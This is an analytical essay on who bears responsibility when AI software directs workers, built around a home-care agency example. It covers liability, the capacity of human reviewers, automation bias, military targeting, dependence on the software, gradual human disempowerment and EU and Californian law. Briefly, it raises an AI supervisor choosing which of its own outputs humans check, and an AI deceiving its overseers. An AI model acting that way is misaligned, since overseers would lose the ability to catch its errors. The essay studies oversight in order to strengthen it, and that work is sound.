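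When an automated system fails, blame often falls on the nearest person, even if that person barely controlled it. Elish (2019) calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* examines several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage that followed. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the human operator.

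The care worker is in this position. The client's family saw her leave, and the agency's records show that she tapped "accept". Neither fact reveals the overtime target that shortened the visit. If the agency disciplines her, it can tell the family that it has dealt with the problem without changing the software.

People can also shift blame to the machine. In an experiment with 1,261 managers, some read that an "AI employee" had written a document containing errors, while others read that it came from an AI tool. Among managers whose firms already listed AI agents on their organisational charts, the "AI employee" label shifted perceived accountability from the manager to the AI. An AI can't lose its licence or compensate a client, so shifting accountability to it doesn't help a client harmed by the errors.

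In *AI and Responsibility* (2025), Maximilian Kiener argues that numerous people are responsible for harm caused by AI, so the basic problem isn't a lack of responsible people. On this view, we can hold several people responsible for a short visit. The owner chose to rely on a target, the overseer accepted a job that she couldn't do properly, and the developer sold software that had no way to report illness. Each could be responsible for their own part even if none of them controlled the whole.

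Kiener's view fits the agency better, since its staff and suppliers could have chosen differently at several points. It fits less well when everyone took reasonable care and the software still failed in a way nobody could have expected. Oimann and Tollon (2024) think that researchers in this debate often talk past each other because they leave their assumptions about responsibility unstated. Some treat responsibility as a fact about a person that exists before anyone blames them, while others think it depends on our practices of holding people to account. The second group can close a responsibility gap by changing those practices, but the first may think that this only finds someone to bear the consequences.

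Sharing responsibility among many people also doesn't prevent a moral crumple zone. If five people share responsibility for a harm, the one with the least power may still take most of the blame. Köbis, in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, describes three layers of responsibility, starting with users who knowingly or subtly encourage unethical behaviour. If the agency's owner set a target she knew would hurt clients, she would belong to that first layer, and the care worker would not.

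In another paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener asks whether people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by saying that they do. The agency's owner could announce that she takes responsibility for every instruction the software sends. This would give families someone to question and make it harder to blame the care worker. But her announcement would be worth much less without money to compensate clients and a willingness to change the software.

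### One wrong dose

Suppose the AI supervisor tells a care worker to give a client two tablets instead of one because the client's doctor has changed the dose. The doctor had actually changed another client's dose, and the software confused the two clients' records. The care worker believes this and follows the instruction, and the client ends up in hospital. Krook, whose analysis mainly concerns UK law, offers a way to work out who might be liable.

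"Agent" has two legal meanings here. In the law of agency, an agent acts on behalf of somebody else, the principal, as an estate agent does for a landlord. An AI agent also acts for the firm that uses it, but it can't take on an agent's duties because it isn't a legal person. In criminal law, an innocent agent is a person whom somebody uses, without her knowledge, to commit a crime.

The care worker performed the harmful act, but most serious crimes also require a guilty mind. In an old English case, *Saunders and Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she gave it to their child, not knowing it was poisoned. The child died, and the court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife. The care worker likewise didn't know she was doing harm. Her position would be worse if she had noticed the label said one tablet and deliberately avoided asking, because the law can treat wilful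 ignorance as knowledge.

She could still be liable for negligence if a reasonable care worker would have checked the label. Krook expects that people who take tasks from AI agents may acquire a duty to check for errors and unlawful orders, and that this duty will grow as the risks become better known. This would give workers a reason to question instructions. It could also worsen the moral crumple zone if employers expect workers to check everything without giving them the time or information to do so.

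If the owner had known that the dose was dangerous and let the instruction go out in order to harm the client, she would be in the husband's position. But she intended no harm, so responsibility doesn't pass to her through an innocent agent. The client would probably have to show that she was negligent, which means proving that she owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused him a foreseeable injury. His case would be strong if the software had confused records before and she had done nothing, but much weaker if this was the first such error after careful testing. She would be guilty of a crime only if her negligence showed an extreme disregard for life and safety.

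An employer is normally also liable for an employee's negligence at work. This helps the client if the care worker should have checked the label, but not if she behaved reasonably. If a person in the office had confused the two records, the agency would usually be liable for the mistake. Software can't be negligent in law, so when it makes the same mistake, there may be no negligent employee for the agency to be liable for. Replacing a human scheduler with an AI supervisor may therefore make it harder for the client to get compensation, even if the software makes fewer mistakes.

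Legislators could fix this by giving AI agents enough legal capacity for their principals to be held responsible for them. Krook discusses this idea but rejects making AI agents themselves responsible for crimes, partly because nobody knows how to punish them. He also considers a rule modelled on the Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of an animal known to be dangerous liable regardless of fault. Under such a rule, an owner who knew that her software confused medical records would be liable for the wrong dose even if she had tried to prevent it. The rule would not apply if she had not known about the danger.

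The developer is further from the harm, and the client might struggle to prove that the developer could have foreseen this error. The developer could also argue that it followed practices accepted by a responsible body of professionals, though a court can reject practices that don't stand up to logic. If the agency had switched off a check that compared doses with prescriptions, the developer could say that this broke the chain of causation. Krook suggests that courts could instead infer a company's state of mind from its systems, as they can in Australia. A developer that sold medication software with hardly any testing might then count as reckless even if no individual employee was. Krook also proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. For developers, it would cover harm to the public and systemic risks, but probably not one client's overdose. For users and people who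 carry out an AI agent's tasks, it would cover risks that are common knowledge. If everyone knew that such software confuses records, the agency and the care worker might each be liable for the overdose without being at fault.

Krook finds a clear responsibility gap. He considers five scenarios with four parties each, and a party is clearly liable in only one of the 20 outcomes. In ten more, liability depends on what the person knew, intended or neglected. This count exaggerates the gap, because five of the outcomes concern the AI agent itself, which he doesn't want the law to punish, and because a victim needs only one liable party who can pay.

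Krook's scenario with an unidentified user is more worrying for workers, because the worker may be the only person the police can find. He notes that the police may then have a strong incentive to hold her responsible. The agency that employs the care worker is easy to find, but she faces a similar risk if it controls all the records. She can show that she acted on an instruction only if a copy survives, so the original instruction should stay on her phone after the agency corrects the dose in its own system.

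## Human review of an AI supervisor and the power to replace it

A saved copy of the wrong instruction may protect the care worker from blame, but the client is already in hospital by the time anyone reads it. Someone in the office might have caught the error before the instruction reached the worker's phone.

People can have three powers over an AI supervisor. Review means examining a decision and judging whether it is right. A veto stops the decision. Withdrawal ends the AI's authority to make decisions of that kind, so that people or another system make them instead.

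Different people often hold these powers. An inspector who reads last month's records can review the home-care agency's decisions but can't stop them. The overseer can restore a shortened visit but can't cancel the software contract. The owner can cancel it but may never have looked at a single instruction.

| Power | Time | Information | Standing | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Enough to form a judgement | The instruction, the reasons for it and the client's condition | Access to the records | A way to judge the case without the software |
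| Veto | Enough to act before the harm happens | Evidence that this instruction is wrong | Authority to stop it, and no penalty for doing so | Something else for the care worker to do |
| Withdrawal | Weeks or months to prepare, with a faster procedure for emergencies | A pattern across many instructions | Authority over the contract and the staff | People or another system that can take over |

An overseer needs alternatives to the AI's decision, a need that is easy to overlook. If she blocks a shortened visit while the next client is waiting, she also has to find another care worker or persuade that client to wait. She needs information just as much, because a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what an AI agent has done or when to pause it (Passi and Singh, 2026, *The Oversight Fallacy*).

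### Forty reviewers or two

Suppose the agency has 200 care workers and each receives six instructions an hour, such as where to go next, when to leave and which tasks to skip. That makes 1,200 instructions an hour. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each, reviewing them all takes 2,400 minutes every hour, so the agency needs 40 reviewers, or one for every five care workers.

Few agencies would pay for enough reviewers to check every instruction. The obvious compromise is for software to flag 5% of the 1,200 instructions issued each hour, which leaves 60 to review, a load two people can manage.

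Now suppose that 12 of the 1,200 instructions would harm somebody. The flagging catches nine of them, and the reviewers stop six of those. Six harmful instructions still reach the care workers every hour, or 48 in an eight-hour day. Reviewers never saw three of each hour's six, and they approved the other three.

The agency could try to improve this in several ways:

| Arrangement | Reviewers | Harmful instructions stopped per hour | Harmful instructions that pass |
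|---|---|---|---|
| Review of flagged instructions | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Two people independently check each flagged instruction | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Reviewers never miss a harmful instruction they see | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| The flagging catches all 12 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Review of every instruction | 40 | 8 | 4 |

If a reviewer always stops two-thirds of the harmful instructions she sees, as the calculation assumes, hiring 38 more people prevents only two more harms an hour. The reviewers' success rate would probably fall, because only one instruction in 100 would be harmful and they would get bored. Even among the flagged instructions, 51 out of 60 are harmless, so a reviewer who approved them all without reading them would be right 85% of the time.

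### Who sets the flagging rule

Whoever sets the flagging rule decides which 60 instructions the reviewers see each hour and which 1,140 go out unread, and so takes over much of the reviewers' control of the schedule. That person might be the owner, who can afford only two reviewers and sets the threshold to match, or a vendor engineer who chose a default setting years ago. If the rule ignores shortened visits, even a conscientious reviewer will never see the sick client's case. The problem is worse if the AI supervisor decides what to flag, because it then chooses which of its own instructions people check.

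A simulation of payments under SNAP, the US food assistance programme, illustrates the limits of better flagging. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) initially assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that people correct 80% of the real errors it flags. When the simulated AI flagged every detectable error, 21 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors by reviewing only flagged cases. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases, which could still contain errors of a kind the AI couldn't detect, brought the number to 27.

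The agency could likewise have its reviewers check some unflagged instructions at random. Checking twenty an hour would take 40 minutes of one reviewer's time. In a five-day week, the reviewers would find about two of the 120 harmful instructions that the flagging had missed. Finding two would do little to protect clients directly, but if both instructions were for short visits to people who were ill, they might be enough to show that the rule ignores illness. The EDPS warns that sampling usually finds harm only after it has happened, and recommends larger samples where the risk is high, which for the agency would include clients just home from hospital.

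### How well reviewers catch errors

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own check should have led them to reject it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a test for it by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. If the agency's reviewers did no better than the very experienced radiologists, they would stop about four of the nine flagged harms instead of six.

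Other studies report much smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had medical experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, the experts gave up a correct judgement because of wrong advice. In 29 others, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and found automation bias in 9.0% of responses in one group and 3.9% in the other.

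These percentages are lower partly because they measure something different. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right or the expert had already made a mistake. The radiologists' 19.8% and 45.5% cover only cases where the advice was wrong, which are the relevant cases for a reviewer facing a harmful instruction.

The conditions of review also matter. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change the 7% figure but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

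Explanations do not always help reviewers catch mistakes. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Their choices became significantly less accurate when wrong recommendations came with easily understood explanations. A message such as "client usually needs only 20 minutes" could mislead an overseer in the same way, because it sounds reasonable but leaves out what the client needs today.

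### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. Two are that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Three others are that the people overseeing it know what to do, are able to do it, and have the right intentions.

The other seven assumptions concern how people and systems work together. Organisations wrongly assume that automation doesn't influence human judgement, that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it, and that this person has real authority to decide. They also wrongly assume that people and machines together do better than either alone, that the person supervising has workable means to override the system, that transparency improves oversight, and that oversight can make up for a defective system.

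Employment offices in Poland used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could formally override the result, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override it. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

Australia's Robodebt system matched tax and welfare records to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. Staff were responsible for checking the debt notices, but their targets were based on how many they issued, and many processed them without a proper review. A larger team would not have solved this problem because managers wanted speed.

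Reviewers may also put the organisation first without being set a target. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some of whom received recommendations from a fair AI and others from a biased one. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the biased one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The agency's overseer may therefore approve short visits because she knows the owner worries about overtime, even if nobody has told her to.

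### Finding out why review fails

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to find which part of an oversight arrangement is failing. Monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, she must be able to act, and a suitable action must be feasible in the circumstances. At the agency, the client's illness doesn't appear on the overseer's screen, so training her to pay closer attention wouldn't help.

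They also distinguish three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs, systemic oversight changes the AI or the way people work with it, and compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. In their hospital example, a radiologist overrides wrong results and reports the pattern. A clinical lead then uses those overrides as evidence for suspending the AI for the affected conditions, and informs the vendor.

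The agency could copy this. Six vetoes an hour add up to 48 a day, enough that someone should investigate the software. The owner could decide in advance that if reviewers find more than a certain number of harmful instructions about clients just home from hospital, people will schedule those visits until the vendor fixes the fault. But someone has to be responsible for counting. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found that two official overseers might each leave the job to the other.

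The agency also needs to know how many errors its reviewers miss, which their approvals alone can't reveal. Airport security software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable intervals, then tells the screener whether she found them. The agency could test its reviewers in the same way by inserting a few harmful instructions, provided it removed them before they reached a care worker. If reviewers caught only four out of nine, the owner would know that having a human approve every flagged decision doesn't reliably stop harmful instructions.

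### How many questions the software asks

An overseer who can only approve or reject has much less influence than one the software consults while planning. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) make this difference precise with computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can compute. They model the software as an oracle machine, a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source (the "oracle", here a person) and continue with the answer.

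If T is the program and f is the function that gives the person's answer to each question, the whole system computes Tᶠ. A question is "real" only if the answer can send the program down different paths, and those paths don't all have the same set of possible results. The person can also stop the program, but a stop doesn't count as a result. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three set-ups:

- **Trivial monitoring:** The program asks no real questions. The person can only let it continue or stop it. Mathematically, the program computes a total function that doesn't depend on the person.
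- **Endpoint action:** The program asks exactly one real question, at the end, and the answer is the result. This corresponds to a many-one reduction.
- **Involved interaction:** The program asks more than one real question, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

The overseer has trivial monitoring if she can only accept or reject one finished schedule, and endpoint action if she can choose from several. In an involved interaction, the software might ask her during planning whether a client is well enough for a short visit, and build the rest of the day around her answer. Questions can also help her choose among more schedules than she could review in a list, since twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish 2²⁰ schedules, or just over a million.

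Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives people the most influence, but warn that a long series of questions can tire people and may hardly affect the outcome. Even trivial monitoring is useful, because stopping a wrong dose could save a client's life. It also requires less skill, since a person may recognise a bad schedule without being able to draw up a good one.

They also claim that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explanation and clear responsibility. When the software asks a person many questions, the record shows more of what went into the decision, but it is harder to tell which answer caused a harm. When the person only gives a single approval at the end, their contribution is clear, but the rest of the process is opaque.

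The trade-off seems real but avoidable. The mathematics distinguishes the three set-ups but doesn't define responsibility or explanation, so the claim rests on an informal argument. The agency could rerun the planning software with one of the overseer's answers changed and see whether the client still gets 20 minutes. That would often identify the answer that mattered, but not if several answers interact or the software behaves differently each time.

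Responsibility may also be easy to assign but fall on the wrong person. Chiodo and colleagues describe the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept misclassifying her, since Uber hadn't programmed it to recognise a jaywalker. It first warned the safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact, when the driver could do almost nothing. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at her phone, and criminal liability fell on her rather than on Uber.

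Putting the overseer's name on every approved visit would give the agency the same kind of clarity. The owner can be held responsible for her overtime target without anyone knowing which of the overseer's twenty answers was decisive. The trade-off is therefore mainly a problem for dividing blame among the people who answered the software's questions, and much less for holding the organisation to account.

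### Twenty seconds for a target

Disputes over AI in warfare show that a person's approval reveals little about how carefully they reviewed a decision. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender, an Israeli military system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One of his sources, quoted in Longreads (2024), said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". The source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male. According to The Conversation, Abraham also reported that Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases.

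At 20 seconds per target, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour, and about 18 of them would be errors. Checking the target's sex would not save any man whom the system had wrongly marked.

The Israeli army rejected this account, saying that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the relevant definitions under international law. It also called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, as Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the army described what its rules require, while the source described what he or she did. Analysts can lack the time to examine targets independently even when the rules require it.

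Later evidence supports some of the concerns without confirming the 20 seconds. In September 2024, Human Rights Watch found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In a Washington Post investigation that December, also carried by the NZ Herald, two people familiar with the operation said that AI had refilled the army's list of targets fast enough for the campaign to continue without interruption. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF increases use of AI for Hamas target acquisition as war continues* (2024) reports that senior officers had argued over whether the AI's recommendations received enough scrutiny. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that the army used AI more for speed than accuracy, but cautions that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

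The investigation also found that the focus on technology had eroded a "culture of warning" in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit where junior analysts had been able to take concerns straight to top commanders. An analyst with 20 seconds per target can veto a few targets at best, but a commander who hears that the system keeps making the same mistake can restrict its use. If analysts' warnings don't reach commanders, review can continue for months without leading anyone to withdraw the system.

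American forces face similar pressure. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports that language models raised the capacity of Maven, the US military's AI platform, from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. The journalist Katrina Manson describes an army targeter who was sceptical at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept". The military says commanders always make the final decision. But in its revised targeting doctrine, it foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*.

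How much time people have to check targets depends partly on how many staff a military assigns. Checking 5,000 targets for an hour each would take 625 people one eight-hour shift. A large military could find that many analysts if it valued the checks enough. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues instead that the present model of oversight can't survive at machine speed. It calls on allied governments to redesign oversight and agree now on which judgements must remain human. Either approach would be better than still requiring human approval but giving people less and less time to decide.

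### Why an AI supervisor can be hard to remove

Even if the agency's reviewers had all the time they needed, they might be unable to do without the AI supervisor. The overseer can lengthen any single visit, but her veto works only because the system she is correcting produces a new plan that fits the day's other 1,999 visits around the change.

Suppose that before the agency bought the software, eight schedulers each planned the work of 25 care workers. They knew which clients disliked which care workers, which streets flooded and who could cover a Sunday at short notice. The agency kept one scheduler to oversee the software and dismissed the other seven. Two years later, many of the clients and staff have changed, and much of what the schedulers knew is out of date. The owner can still cancel the contract, but she would have to hire seven people and teach them the job while the agency kept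 up 2,000 visits a day.

The overseer may lose skill, as care workers may. Gaube and colleagues call it a central dilemma that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that better AI can weaken oversight for this reason. Passi and Singh write that people become complacent about reliable agents, which makes the rare failure harder to notice.

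Suddenly returning control to people who are out of practice can itself be dangerous. When the automated systems on Air France Flight 447 failed in 2009, the pilots could not respond effectively, and the aircraft crashed. The EDPS attributes this partly to their reliance on automation and their poor understanding of it. Similarly, if an agency switched off its AI supervisor after a scandal, staff who were out of practice at scheduling could miss more visits than the software had shortened.

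Replacing an AI supervisor with another AI is often much easier than replacing it with people. Andon Labs reportedly changed the language model behind its shop manager, Luna, while the shop stayed open. A new model may fix a particular fault, and being able to change vendors gives the owner some bargaining power. But changing models doesn't give authority back to people, and the new model may need the old one's notes about clients and staff. If the vendor owns those notes, even switching models becomes difficult.

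Competition makes it expensive to keep people ready to take over. If a scheduler costs $36,000 a year, keeping all seven would add about 35 cents to the cost of each visit, and keeping two would add about 10 cents. These amounts are small, but a rival that keeps no schedulers can offer a local authority a lower price. The owner would also be paying every day for backup staff she might never need.

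The agency could test how dependent it has become on the software by having people schedule one district without it for a day each month. If they need until noon to produce the morning's rota, the owner will find out on a quiet day rather than in a crisis. The exercise would also keep the overseer in practice and show which client records exist only in the AI's notes.

### Gradual disempowerment

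Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this worry from firms to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people's needs. Adopting AI may still be sensible for each firm or government, since those that hold back fall behind. People could try to correct one institution through another, for example by asking the state to regulate firms, but this works less well if the state also depends less on people. They conclude that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI rebels or seizes power.

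This argument applies only partly to AI supervisors. The agency still needs its 200 care workers, so they keep their collective leverage. But the software has replaced the schedulers, who were most capable of running the agency without it.

Delegation also need not lead to disempowerment, because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The paper reserves the term "permanent human disempowerment" for a loss of influence that people have no realistic way to reverse. By this standard, an owner who delegates every schedule but could return to human schedulers within a month has lost very little, and less than an owner who checks every schedule but could never replace the software.

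The online essay *What Success Might Look Like* describes how someone might stay in control of an organisation far beyond her understanding. Alice runs a company whose superintelligent AI does research she can't follow. Her AI assistant, Bob, spends the night turning the research into models and demonstrations, and she questions him for hours before making the main decisions. She only needs to know how the work affects the things she understands and cares about, not how it is done. Similarly, a shopper can tell that her washing machine doesn't work without knowing how to build one.

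Ordinary owners already rely on this kind of control. An airline's owner may be unable to fly a plane, and the agency's owner may be unable to lift a client safely, but she can still judge the agency by whether clients fall, go to hospital or complain. So her inability to follow 9,600 instructions a day doesn't prove that she has lost control.

But an airline's owner also hears from pilots, auditors and accident investigators, who don't all depend on the same source. If the AI supervisor writes the schedule, the summary of complaints and the explanation of both, those documents give the agency's owner no independent way to find out that it is wrong. In the essay, AIs from another company check Bob's work to address this problem. The essay also says that Charlie, the human who questions Bob each morning, could not catch a superintelligent AI that meant to deceive him. The agency's owner is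 in a better position than Charlie because someone can telephone the clients and ask how long the care worker stayed.

The essay's author explicitly assumes that the technical problems of making AI follow human wishes have solutions, and that an international institution stops companies from neglecting oversight to get ahead. These assumptions set aside much of what worries Kulveit and colleagues, who expect competition to reward such neglect. Alice's work is still hard, and the author concedes that the system would eventually fail if everyone in her position stopped trying.

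The two views therefore differ mainly on whether an owner can afford to control what she doesn't fully understand, and less on whether she is able to. Judging by the evidence from reviewers, firms seem unlikely to maintain independent checks and trained replacements if their rivals save money by doing without them. A fairly simple remedy for the agency could be for a local authority that buys home care to require every bidder to keep two schedulers practised and to show once a year that they can run a district without the software. No agency would then lose the contract because of the extra 10 cents a visit.

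## What the law requires when software directs workers

A local authority can require a home-care agency to keep two schedulers practised at scheduling without software, but only while it buys the agency's services. Care workers elsewhere depend on general law. None of the laws discussed here requires a firm to be able to run without its software. These laws give workers some mix of five protections: notice that software is managing them, an explanation of its decisions, a decision by a person, a review afterwards, and a collective say in how the firm uses the software.

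### Who has these rights now

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018 and protects both employees and self-employed workers. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone.

The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, goes further, but only for people who work through digital labour platforms. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), an appeal to governments to adopt the directive's rules, notes that these include platforms for cleaning, health and care work as well as deliveries and rides. Roughly, a firm is a platform if customers request its service at least partly online, organising paid work is an essential part of that service, and the firm uses automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. The home-care agency might therefore be a platform if clients book visits through an app, but not if they telephone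 the office, even though the software would shorten visits in the same way in both cases.

The EU's AI Act covers conventional employers too. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it selects job applicants, decides on promotion or dismissal, monitors and evaluates workers, or allocates tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. Since February 2025, the Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

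California's SB 947 concerns discipline and dismissal. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. Convention 193 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), adopted in June 2026, concerns platform work and binds only countries that ratify it.

Most rules that lawmakers wrote with AI supervisors in mind either cover only platforms or do not yet apply. An ordinary employee in the EU can therefore rely mainly on the GDPR today, along with whatever national labour law adds.

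### Notice

Article 9 of the Platform Work Directive requires platforms to tell workers in writing, by their first working day, which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them. Platforms must also describe the kinds of decision, the main factors and how much each factor counts. If the agency were a platform, it would have to disclose that overtime affects the length of visits. It would also have to announce any change that affects working conditions before making it, so the owner could no longer change the targets overnight without notice.

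Under the AI Act, employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This duty is narrower, since employers must say that they will use the system but not how much overtime counts.

In 2025, California's governor vetoed SB 7, a broader bill that would have required employers to notify workers about automated systems used for many kinds of decisions, including those on pay, schedules and tasks. He objected that this would burden businesses that used even harmless tools. SB 947 is narrower because its notice concerns discipline and dismissal. The care worker would have learned under SB 7 that software was setting her visits, but under SB 947 she may learn about its role only when the agency uses it to discipline or dismiss her.

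Besides requiring notice, the directive bans some data practices even if the platform discloses them. Article 7 forbids platforms from processing data on a worker's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, collecting data while she is neither working nor offering to work, or predicting whether she will join a union. Article 8 requires platforms to assess the risks of their data processing and to seek workers' views when they do so.

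### Explanation

A worker may know that software sets her visits but not why today's lasted 20 minutes. Article 11 of the directive gives platform workers a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, and to a contact person to discuss it with. For the most serious decisions, such as blocking an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.

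The AI Act will give people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system's output leads to a decision that significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The GDPR already requires meaningful information about the logic behind decisions that software makes alone.

How specific this information must be is still unsettled. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that in April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority consulted on draft guidance about the difference between general and specific explanations and how far trade secrets can limit them. The care worker would learn from a general explanation that the software weighs travel time, past visits and overtime, and from a specific one that it cut the visit today because a colleague was ill and overtime was near its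 limit. She needs the specific explanation to argue that the client's illness should have counted for more.

Even a good specific explanation covers only one decision, so it would not have told the crew member why his colleague was always at the bar.

### A decision by a person: Article 22 and the Uber fine

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When a firm relies on the contract or consent exception, people can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

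The largest fine under this article followed a complaint by Brahim Ben Ali and 170 other Uber drivers in France. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helps people obtain their data, supported the complaint, according to its press release *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026). The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, took the complaint to the French regulator, CNIL, in 2020. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

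In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000. According to Hunton, a law firm that summarised the Dutch announcement, Uber used software between 2018 and 2022 to monitor drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. The software automatically deactivated accounts when it detected possible fraud or when ratings fell too low. A Reuters report carried by CNA gives examples of what could look like fraud, such as taking a detour that raised the fare or accepting a trip without intending to complete it.

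The regulators' reasoning follows the wording of Article 22. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the Dutch authority treated Uber's temporary deactivations of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and its temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings, as automated decisions because no human took part in them. The deactivations significantly affected drivers, who could not earn money through Uber while blocked. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about how it made these decisions.

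Uber has appealed and disputes some of the facts. According to CNA, it says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never permanently closed such accounts without human review, and that it never automated permanent deactivation. It also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (*Uber fined nearly 1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions*, 2026) that it had dropped the policies in question years ago. Hunton notes that the Dutch authority also accepts that Uber has changed its practices.

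These replies do not all address the same finding. Article 22 would not prohibit the permanent deactivations if people really decided each one, rather than just signing it off. Uber's reply on temporary suspensions is mostly about how long they lasted, which affects whether they count as significant, but even a few days without fares may well be significant to a driver who rents a car by the week. The figure of 126 covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, so it leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud.

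The fine is large but well below the maximum. It comes to 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover of about €44.5 billion, while the GDPR caps such fines at 4%, or €1.78 billion. Uber may never pay the full fine. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far.

The drivers get none of the fine. PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them. The decision came six years after CNIL received the complaint, which is far too long for someone who has lost her income.

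Article 22's weakness is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a firm might escape it by paying someone to press "approve". The Dutch authority addressed this in draft guidance in 2025, which PPC Land reports requires human assessors to have real authority to overrule the software and to use it when warranted. That is a sensible reading, but only the firm has the records needed to prove that an assessor hardly ever used that authority.

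The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would relax the article by replacing the individual right with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also let a firm decide by automated means alone even if a person could have made the decision. If the EU adopts that wording, a firm in Uber's position could more easily argue that its contracts with drivers made automatic suspensions necessary.

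The Platform Work Directive closes part of this gap for platforms. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision that restricts, suspends or ends a worker's account or contract, or that does comparable harm. It has no exceptions for contracts or consent. Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their systems, give them training and the authority to override decisions, and protect them from punishment for using it. The managers at Polish employment offices who discouraged overrides would have broken this last rule if it had applied to them.

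### "Solely" and "primarily" in California

SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. To address the weakness of "solely", it also requires a person to find other information that corroborates the system's output when an employer relies primarily on it.

Suppose the home-care agency were in California and its software recommended dismissing a care worker for leaving visits early. If the software sent the dismissal letter itself, the agency would be relying solely on the software. If the owner read the recommendation and signed the letter, she would be relying primarily on the software, so someone would have to look for corroboration. They could, for instance, hear the worker's account or ask the clients, who might say they had asked the worker to leave early.

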